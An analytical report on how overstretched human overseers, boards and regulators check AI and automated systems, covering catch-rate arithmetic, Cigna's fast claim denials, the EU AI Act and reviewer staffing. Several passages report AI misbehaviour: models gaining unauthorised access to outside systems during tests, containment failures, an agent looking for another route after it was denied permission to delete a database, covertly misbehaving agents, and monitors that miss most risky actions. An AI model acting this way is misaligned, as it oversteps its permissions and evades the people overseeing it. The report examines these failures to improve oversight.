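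The trust also oversees the directors. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The stock restriction makes the trustees less likely to favour a release for financial reasons, but it doesn't give them more time or better information.

In October 2026 METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed review of one of these reports. It covered the section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was the same, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and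 was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version lacked the information to discover this, no matter how long they read. Anthropic's directors and trustees may have been better placed, because they receive internal criticism as well as the report, but METR's review does not show what they noticed or how long they spent.

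A board could find out what it misses by listing its objections to a risk report before reading an outside review, then comparing its list with the review.

Incidents at the companies do not show which arrangement works better, because there are too few cases and the companies differ in many ways besides how much time their directors have. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to mistakes in a contractor's set-up and considers OpenAI's more serious. All three developers had failures in containing models during testing, though their boards differ.

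### Public officials who share the same experts

The state attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring have ways to make up for their limited time. The agreements require OpenAI's leaders to meet them regularly and to give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the company or in its mission. That is about 15 working days, and the lawyers in their offices have other cases. The attorneys general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which could ease a shortage of both time and knowledge without a larger state payroll, but only if a lawyer in the office has time to notice that an expert is needed. Not For Private Gain notes that there is no public information about how often the meetings take place or what they cover.

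The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, has its own technical staff. Its work includes evaluating advanced models for capabilities that affect national security. Christiano is a senior technical adviser there and is keeping the post while he serves on OpenAI's committee. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not take part in the center's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

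The arrangement protects the center's independence, but it also stops one of its most experienced people from evaluating models there. OpenAI's committee has gained an expert overseer partly by reducing the oversight he can do for the public. This loss would not show in the center's headcount, because he still works there.

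## Whether sign-off by overstretched people gives false assurance

A check gives false assurance when people have more confidence in it than its catch rate justifies. Critics of human sign-off often conflate the claim that overstretched reviewers catch little with the claim that their presence makes everyone else less careful. A weak check is still slightly better than none if only the first claim is true, but it can be worse than none if both are.

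The first claim has good support. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, and patent examiners granted more applications as their hours fell. Boards of independent but busy directors were not detectably more likely than insider-dominated boards to dismiss a failing chief executive. There is far less research on the second claim.

### What an approval tells you

Suppose an AI agent proposes a million actions, 1,000 of which are dangerous, and the reviewer approves every safe one. The table compares a reviewer as good as Anthropic's testers with one as good as Anthropic's automated check.

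| Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions approved | Dangerous actions per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 13.6% | 136 | 864 | 0.86 |
| 89% | 890 | 110 | 0.11 |

In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous and c is the catch rate, the chance that an approved action is dangerous is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Approval by the weaker reviewer lowers an action's chance of being dangerous from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,157. A manager who assumes this reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions would expect 0.10 dangerous actions per 1,000 approved, but the real figure is more than eight times as high.

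Real reviewers also refuse some safe actions, which makes their approval even less informative. If this reviewer refused 3% of safe actions, 0.89 in 1,000 approved actions would be dangerous instead of 0.86. Late in a session, when the catch rate is about 5%, the figure would be 0.98. If a reviewer refused safe and dangerous actions at the same rate, their approval would give no information about whether an action was safe.

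The same arithmetic applies to larger decisions. If a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe to release, approval by a committee with a 13.6% catch rate lowers that chance to 8.8%. Nobody knows the catch rate of any AI safety committee, so nobody can say how much its approval should reassure people.

### Two signatures on one summary

Organisations often respond to a weak check by adding a second signature. If two reviewers each independently catch 13.6% of dangers, and either can stop an action, together they miss 74.6% (0.864 × 0.864) and catch 25.4%.

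But suppose both read the same summary, and it mentions the danger in only 20% of dangerous cases. Each reviewer notices the danger 68% of the time when the summary mentions it, and never otherwise. Alone, each still catches 0.20 × 0.68 = 13.6%. Together they catch

0.20 × (1 − 0.32²) = 18.0%.

A third signature would raise this to 19.3%, and no number of signatures could raise it above 20%. Giving one of the reviewers the original records could help more than adding ten people who read the summary. Tiredness can also make reviewers fail on the same items, for example when a launch deadline overloads both in the same week.

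Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an overseer has to form a judgement at least partly independent of the system, and that a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight. By that standard, a reviewer who reads only the agent's own account of its work is a weak check on the agent, and a second reader of the same account adds little.

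### Whether a weak check makes others careless

Some evidence suggests that people are less careful when another check is in place. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found this among developers who also watched their agents work, and automation bias has a similar effect. But in both cases the same person chose between two ways of checking, so neither shows whether engineers test a model less thoroughly because a committee will sign off on it later.

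The board research partly contradicts the idea that people relax merely because somebody else is checking. If they did, directors should have worked harder when the company's investors or other directors were distracted, but they usually did less. However, they may have stopped trying because nobody would question them, which is a different mechanism. A nominal check also differs from a lapse in attention, because engineers may believe the check is working.

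An AI developer could test the second claim by telling a random half of its teams that a senior reviewer will examine their safety reports, telling the other half that their own approval is final, and counting the faults in each group's reports before any reviewer sees them. The teams expecting review might do worse because they rely on the reviewer, or better because they want to avoid embarrassment.

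A weak check is worth having only if other people barely relax because of it. A reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate lets through 86.4% of dangerous actions. If developers become less careful because she is there and produce 16% more dangerous actions, about as many get through as would without her (1.16 × 0.864 ≈ 1). With an 89% catch rate, developers would have to produce about nine times as many before the check did net harm.

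### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

Lawmakers may relax too. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The argument runs as follows:

1. An algorithm that helps decide who goes to prison or receives benefits may be inaccurate, biased or blind to individual circumstances.
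2. Policymakers allow its use on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They defer to wrong advice even after training, and when they do override an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
4. The condition therefore removes an objection to the algorithm without removing the fault behind it.

Green gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the score's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway, because it can improve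 sentencing only by influencing some sentences. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

The research on overrides and automation bias supports the third step. The fourth is harder to establish, because the 41 documents show what policymakers assumed, but not whether governments would have rejected the flawed algorithms without an oversight rule. Governments might have used the same algorithms with no human check. The argument also concerns people who judge individual decisions as an algorithm makes them. It applies much better to a user approving an agent's commands than to a board committee, which can ask whether the company should use the system at all.

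Green would make government agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. This would move the decision to people who could reject the whole system. Limited attention would still be a problem, because somebody would have to read the justification closely enough to find any flaws.

### Who gets the blame

An overseer who has little real control can still be the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

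Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument operators relied on suggested there was plenty, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Filters in the plant's pipes had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. News reports mostly blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic causes, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

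Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information in conditions that designers and managers had created. A shortage of time can put an overseer in the same position. If she has the formal power to stop any action but only two seconds to consider each one, she has little control over what gets through, yet the log will show her name next to every approval.

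Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

If organisations can pass the blame to a reviewer, they have less reason to fix the system or reduce her workload. These cases make that plausible, but they do not show how often it happens. After Three Mile Island, the commission also recommended better control rooms, so blaming the operators did not stop investigators from looking for other problems.

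### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Software called PxDx flagged treatments that were not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

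At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Giving each one five minutes would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. However conscientious they were, the doctors signing the denials could not have found that much time. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

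One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of vitamin D deficiency, although such a record would normally have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer looked at his medical record and overturned the denial, correcting a mistake that the second Cigna doctor's sign-off had not caught.

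The reviews were too fast for doctors to have been judging individual cases, but their speed does not show how many denials were wrong. If the list was accurate, most of the denials may have been right. Appeals would not reveal the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna replied publicly that the reporting was misleading and that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company said that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that no patient goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It added that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. It also said that PxDx is simple sorting without algorithms or AI, and that Cigna's doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

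These points suggest that the harm to most patients was small. But the dispute is about the 6% of claims that Cigna did not pay automatically. Cigna said that doctors review these, but did not say how long the reviews take. It had earlier told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, described similar pressure in reviews done before treatment. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked how long its doctors spent on these decisions. Day said she found mistakes in the files, including one where a nurse listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, and that her managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one former employee's account, but the multitask model predicts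 the same outcome when an employer measures speed and cannot easily measure carefulness.

#### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, who had offered no evidence against Cigna's records. He also dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because, Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

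The claims about how Cigna made its decisions survived for some plaintiffs, whose plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx satisfied this because its doctors controlled the process. Hilton (2025) reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected a reading that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California also addressed a California law that requires a qualified health professional to make such denials, and said that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

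Courts assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm or that its decisions on these claims broke federal benefits law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and both sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed for a larger group of patients. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

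### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Article 14 requires builders to design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

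These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have or how many cases she can handle. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 also lets organisations decide how to organise their own resources for oversight. An employer could appoint a trained person with full authority, give her 500 decisions a day, and argue that it had complied.

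Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act's introductory text says it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either looked carefully.

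Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions with legal or similarly serious effects when they rest solely on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture by a person does not exempt a decision from this rule. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time, but a person cannot consider all the data in a second or two, so the guidelines indirectly require enough time for review. They do so more clearly than the AI Act does.

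According to Green, the 2018 guidelines and 2020 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator also treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human has no real role. Agreement alone is a poor test, because a careful reviewer also agrees with a reliable system almost every time, and a reviewer who has to disagree more often will start overriding correct decisions.

These rules mostly do not cover the oversight of advanced AI. A programmer who approves an agent's commands is not usually overseeing a high-risk system in the Act's sense, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how long a developer's board should spend on a safety report.

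### What a weak check can still do

The catch rate counts only the dangers that a reviewer stops, but a check may also deter people from creating some dangers in the first place. An employee thinking of leaving a failed test out of a safety report doesn't know whether the overseer will notice. If the chance of discovery is 13.6%, the employee can expect to lose by omitting the test whenever the penalty is more than about seven times the gain. The study of distracted investors by Liu, Low and colleagues offers some support for deterrence, because directors did less when their investors stopped watching, even though funds seldom vote against a director.

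Deterrence works only on people who know they are doing something wrong and fear the consequences, so it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. It also stops working once people learn that nobody reads the documents.

Having a named overseer, even a busy one, also means that somebody has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, has used its power to delay models. A person who approves almost everything may still act when a colleague brings her a specific warning. This benefit depends more on her authority and on other people's willingness to come to her than on how many documents she reads.

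Sign-off also creates a record. Cigna kept monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and journalists used them to show how fast the reviews were. But a record is only useful if somebody acts on it. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The lecturer used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once, wanting to check the quality of the feedback first. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

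Finally, naming an overseer can make clear who is responsible. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports a 2026 interview with The Register in which Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that organisations can keep this benefit without relying on a person to approve each action. He compares approval prompts to alarms in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones she responds more slowly and eventually misses a real emergency. He says people who approve an agent's actions likewise start well and soon do "a poor job".

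Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it is acting for. Fixed rules block destructive actions, and each agent has limited permissions that depend on its task. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the step that went wrong.

Brandwine's description of declining attention fits the experiments, but The Next Web gives no figures showing that Amazon's system prevents more harm. Amazon also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The person who deploys an agent could become a new moral crumple zone, because they may not foresee what it does. Brandwine says, for example, that an agent may fixate on deleting a database and look for another route when told it lacks permission. The deployer does have more control than someone answering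 prompts, because they can choose the agent's task before it starts. Holding them responsible is fairest if they also have the time and authority to restrict what the agent can do.

The case for keeping a weak check is therefore strongest when everyone treats it as weak. A committee can keep its power to stop a release while its company publishes how long members spent on the decision and which records they read. Outsiders could then see that six directors had spent an hour on a summary, and would know not to rely on their approval as if the directors had tested the model themselves.

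## Working out how many AI safety overseers are needed

An organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs before it finds out from their mistakes. For work that arrives as separate items, such as flagged conversations or incident reports, the sum is

reviewers needed = items per week × hours per item ÷ usable review hours per person.

Items per week means everything a person has to decide, including false alarms. Hours per item is the average time for a careful review, including writing down the reasons and following up anything suspicious. Usable review hours are the hours left in a person's week after meetings, training, leave and other duties, excluding any when she is too tired to review well.

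In an invented example, an AI developer's monitors flag 1,000 records a week, and a careful review of each takes 12 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 200 hours, so the developer needs ten people who can each spend 20 hours a week on reviews. If it hires only three, they have 60 hours between them, or 3.6 minutes per record. They could instead spend 12 minutes on each of 300 records and leave 700 unread.

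Whether reviewers should hurry through every record or read fewer carefully depends on how much the catch rate falls when they hurry. Suppose they catch 80% of the dangerous records they study for 12 minutes and 30% of those they study for 3.6 minutes. Hurrying through all 1,000 records then catches 30% of the dangerous ones. In the same time, reviewers could read 300 records carefully, which would catch 24% if the 300 were picked at random and 40% if risk scores put half of the dangerous records among them.

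Ten reviewers is also a minimum, because a backlog grows without limit when a team works at full capacity. To keep the team at 80% of capacity, the company would need 13.

The number of items to review depends heavily on how often the monitors raise false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. Reviewing those at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, which would require 100 reviewers with 20 usable hours each. Halving the false-alarm rate would reduce that to 50 reviewers, but a stricter threshold for raising an alarm usually means missing more real dangers.

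The review time each item needs is harder to estimate. The current average is a bad guide because overstretched reviewers may already be hurrying. A company could instead test reviewers on items it knows are dangerous, under different time limits, and find the point where more time stops raising the share they catch.

### When everyone has to read the same report

Ten reviewers can divide 1,000 records among themselves, but each member of a safety committee should read the whole risk report before a release, so adding members does not reduce how much each one has to read.

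In another invented example, a report has 200 pages and takes three minutes a page to read. Each committee member needs ten hours to read it, six to question staff and look at the underlying records, and four for meetings. That is 20 hours per release, or 120 hours a year for six releases. A director who spends 300 hours a year on a board and a tenth of that on safety has 30 hours, enough for one and a half releases. Each member is therefore 90 hours short every year, regardless of the committee's size.

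The time available before a deadline can be a tighter limit than the yearly total. A director with 300 hours a year has about six a week, so if the report arrives a week before the decision, she has less than a third of the time she needs, even if she drops all her other board work. Sending the report a month ahead would help, but the model may change in the meantime.

Five members could divide the report and read 40 pages each in two hours. But then nobody would see that a test result in one part undermines a claim in another.

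### Ways to give overseers more time

An employer can protect an overseer's hours by reserving part of her week for review and stopping other managers from claiming it. The evidence for this is better than for most remedies, because patent examiners refused more applications when they had more hours, and directors performed better after losing a seat on another board. Reserving 20 hours a week for each of ten reviewers takes the equivalent of five full-time jobs. Reserving hours fails if the work grows and the hours stay fixed. If the queue doubled to 2,000 records, the same reviewers would have six minutes for each, so the employer also has to protect the time per record.

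Limiting committee members' outside posts removes other demands on their time, and the natural experiments on distracted directors suggest that this would improve monitoring. But the company may lose experts, and a limit on board seats doesn't account for a member's main job. A committee could instead calculate the hours it needs, 120 a year in the example above, and appoint only people who commit to them. This won't work if candidates promise whatever the company asks for, so the committee would have to record the hours members actually work.

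Part-time directors can also have full-time staff who investigate between meetings. Two employees working 1,600 hours a year each would have 3,200 hours, compared with 150 for five directors with 30 hours each. The evidence for using such staff is indirect and comes mostly from problems with outside advisers. Shapira and colleagues warn that advisers are expensive and rarely answer for failures, and that once they leave, nobody on the board feels responsible for the subject. Permanent staff would avoid the last problem, but they would still choose what the directors see. If managers can promote or dismiss them, they may soften bad news, so the committee should control those decisions.

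Staff who find a danger also need someone who can get it discussed by the board. Many companies have a lead independent director, who coordinates the outside directors. But Shapira and colleagues report that companies commonly let this director advise on the board's agenda but not approve it. They suggest requiring companies to disclose whether the director can approve the agenda or only advise on it.

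Spare staff help a team keep up routine review during a crisis. If an incident takes two of the ten reviewers away for four weeks, the team loses 160 hours and leaves 800 records unread. With 12 reviewers, the remaining ten could just keep up. Without spare staff, the hours have to come from other work, as when bank supervisors spent less time on small banks in order to deal with troubled ones.

The cost is two more salaries for people who look underused in a normal week. Managers will be tempted to give them routine work, which would use up the spare capacity. The extra overseers could instead spend quiet weeks re-reviewing old decisions and practising for emergencies. Jarmak worries that people who handle only rare emergencies lose their sense of how the system normally behaves. This idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial control rooms, and applying it to AI agents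 is an analogy that still needs testing.

An organisation can also ask people for fewer but larger decisions, such as approving an agent's plan instead of each command. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps partly because they read plans more closely. But they may miss a bad step in a reasonable plan, or the agent may later depart from the plan. Jarmak therefore recommends always requiring human approval for actions that nobody can undo, and giving an agent more freedom with one type of action at a time. Hundreds of safe restarts of a service do not show that the agent can safely change the system's passwords.

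Reviewing three large releases a year instead of six small ones would reduce a committee's reading only if the reports were less than twice as long. A larger release may also be harder to refuse, because more of the company's plans depend on it.

### The case against giving boards more duties

Shapira and colleagues object that requiring directors to oversee another subject worsens their overload. Each duty looks reasonable to the regulator that imposes it, but no regulator is responsible for the total. A climate regulator has no reason to drop its requirement because a cybersecurity regulator is about to add one. A legal duty to oversee AI safety would therefore take directors' time from other subjects, which might matter more at some companies.

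Shapira and colleagues also doubt that AI tools would free directors' time. A tool may summarise papers on twelve subjects, but if the agenda has room for five, directors still have to leave out seven. Monitoring tools could even add to the agenda by producing more warnings. Directors who ignore a warning risk a lawsuit if it turns out to be right, and setting the tool to report only the worst problems could look like deliberate neglect. They compare adding such tools to adding lanes to a highway when the congestion comes from a toll booth.

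Under one proposal, regulators would set rules for companies' conduct and stop requiring board involvement. After something went wrong, courts would still judge whether directors had neglected a critical subject. Delaware's courts already work roughly like this. They criticised Blue Bell's board for failing to discuss food safety, which was critical because the company sold only ice cream.

A developer of advanced AI looks more like Blue Bell than like a company with many unrelated risks, so its board should probably discuss safety even under this approach. The objection is stronger against laws that would make directors approve a long list of separate safety documents. Rules of conduct could replace some of those approvals. For example, a rule requiring automated monitors on every evaluation would have covered the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack without taking any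 of the directors' time.

Relying on courts is riskier, because a judgment after a catastrophe cannot undo it. Regulators also cannot assume that companies will fix overload on their own. Shapira and colleagues note that an overloaded board is less likely to challenge the chief executive, who may prefer it that way.

### Letting an AI system choose what people review

AI filtering reduces the number of items people have to review, rather than adding reviewer hours. An AI system checks every item, handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. This is already normal for coding agents. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists Anthropic's automated check as the starting mode on every subscription plan.

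How much time a filter saves depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence level below which a clinician would review the answer, then tested that rule on the other half. The rule had to provide 95% statistical confidence that the system and clinicians together would be right at least 76% of the time.

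| System | Accuracy without review | Cases needing human review | Estimated accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If 1,000 such cases arrived each week and each review took 12 minutes, GPT-5.4 would need 78 hours of review and Sonnet 5 would need 59. At 20 usable hours per person, GPT-5.4 would need four reviewers and Sonnet 5 would need three. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

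These shares depend on the details of the test. A system with coarse confidence levels may have to send people many more cases than the target requires, so the ranking can change with the target. Of two other systems with the same accuracy, the one with the more informative confidence needed people to review 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other. Such excess review does not explain Sonnet 5's advantage, because Sonnet 5 needed less review and still ended up with the higher estimated accuracy.

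Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review these cases. Lowering the assumed accuracy to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. If overstretched reviewers hurry and become less accurate, the organisation could therefore have to send them more cases to meet its target, which would make them hurry even more.

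Reviewers can stop only the dangerous items that a filter sends them, and their own accuracy limits how many of those they stop. If the filter sends them a share f of the dangerous items and they stop a share c of those, the overall catch rate is f × c. In the invented example, three hurried reviewers who looked at every item stopped 30% of the dangerous ones. With a filter that lets them spend 12 minutes per item, they stop 80% of the dangerous items they see. The filter is therefore better than hurried review only if it sends them more than 37.5% of the dangerous items (0.30 ÷ 0.80). If it sends them 90%, the overall catch rate is 72%.

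A filter that does well on ordinary cases may do much worse on difficult ones. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested Claude Code's automated check on deliberately ambiguous cases and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They emphasize that this workload differs from ordinary use.

Filtering can still work better than having people review everything. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on AI agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A good filter also makes dangerous items more common among those people see, which should reduce their tendency to overlook rare targets.

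#### Checking what the filter lets through

Reviewers who see only flagged items cannot know what the filter missed, so some need to review items it cleared. Random sampling is a weak test when dangerous items are rare. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen cleared items and find nothing dangerous, as many as 1% of cleared items could still be dangerous, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no dangerous items about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the filter clears 100,000 items a week, up to 1,000 dangerous items could get through each week. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 items, which would take 6,000 hours at 12 minutes each.

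Jarmak recommends sampling more heavily from places where the monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. This weighting can make the estimate depend on very few items. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) compared AI and human readings of administrative texts and estimated that all three AI models disagreed with one human reader on 16.8% of texts. Without two heavily weighted texts, the estimate fell to 4.3%.

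Using another AI system to check the sample is cheaper, but it may have the same blind spots. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit of 56,198 web pages. Every page had a recorded review status, but some were reviewed much more closely than others. The researchers had a single AI model check 300 of the lower-priority pages for problems. *Counting Under Disagreement* warns that agreement among AI models does not prove they are right, and uses a human-checked sample to correct them.

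### What oversight is like as a job

The staffing formula treats a reviewer's usable hours as fixed, but people may review less carefully if they find the work pointless. In a study by Faas and colleagues, exam markers found checking every answer ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were and how the AI system reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers.

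The three-month study of university tutors gives a better picture of ordinary work, because the tutors did their reviews alongside their teaching. Students had 2,493 conversations with the AI assistant. Each of the eight tutors had to review at least five a week, so together they had to review at least 480 or so over twelve weeks, about a fifth of the total. Faas and colleagues found that the tutors could manage this workload. The tutors complained more about repetition than about the amount of work, and one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

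The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. More time would not have settled which view was right. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot settle it either, because somebody in charge has to decide how the AI system should behave.

After the first two months, the researchers added features to the tutors' software. Tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. Most tutors also reported feeling more capable at the task afterwards. However, reviewers who can choose could pick the most interesting conversations instead of the riskiest. A safety team could assign the high-risk conversations and let reviewers choose from the rest.

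Students' use of a learning assistant is a low-stakes subject, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it cannot show that more satisfied reviewers are better ones. But the tutors rarely learned what happened to the problems they reported, and the study does suggest that an organisation should tell its reviewers this.

### Measuring whether attention is adequate

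The most direct measure is the share of planted test items that reviewers catch, as in the experiment Anthropic ran with paid testers, but an employer needs many items to assess one person. If a reviewer sees 20 planted items in a month and stops 16, her true catch rate could plausibly be as much as 18 percentage points above or below the measured 80%. For a team of ten who see 200 items between them, the margin is about six points. At 12 minutes each, the 200 items would take 40 hours, or 5% of the team's review time.

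People tend to overlook fewer dangers when they see them often, so planted items can raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. This is useful, but the measured rate holds only while the tests continue. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items, and a high catch rate on obvious dangers is weak evidence that reviewers will catch subtle ones.

The time a reviewer spends on each item is easy to record. A time too short to read the document shows that nobody read it properly, as with Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, but a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the page open. Recording time is most useful when some items are planted, because the results show how many minutes a reviewer needs to catch most of the dangers.

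A low rejection rate is a warning sign, but it can also mean that few items are bad. Jarmak suggests recording changes and timeouts as well as approvals and rejections. A reviewer who corrects every database query before approving it has an approval rate of 100%, even though every query the agent wrote was wrong. If unchanged approvals and actions that people later have to reverse both become more common, the reviewer is probably missing more mistakes.

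Repeat reviews show whether people decide consistently, but a very consistent reviewer can still be wrong. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023), seven reviewers each reviewed an average of 179 of their own images again. Three gave the same answers as before, and the others changed only two or three answers. Yet when two people reviewed the same image, they disagreed in 8.9% of cases.

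A second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision, and someone has to settle any disagreement between them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that this extra work is necessary because one review per item is generally not enough to work out how accurate the AI system is when nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are.

An organisation can also ask reviewers to explain past decisions. Jarmak proposes asking them what an action would affect, how to reverse it and which evidence supports it, before showing them the answers. A chair could ask committee members which result in a risk report worried them most. Such questions can reveal that a reviewer never understood what she approved. However, someone who speaks fluently may invent a good reason afterwards, and even careful reviewers may forget the details. The questions work best within days of the decision.

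The hours per item in a staffing plan have to include time for following up, because even attentive reviewers achieve little if nobody acts on what they find. In 31% of the failed AI agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a problem but no response corrected it. The study included only failures, so it would have left out most successful corrections.

Jarmak found a more basic fault in a queue that was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. Some scripts let actions through when a component was missing, so the agent could act without approval however many reviewers there were. An organisation can look for this fault by having a reviewer reject a harmless test action and checking that the action is blocked.
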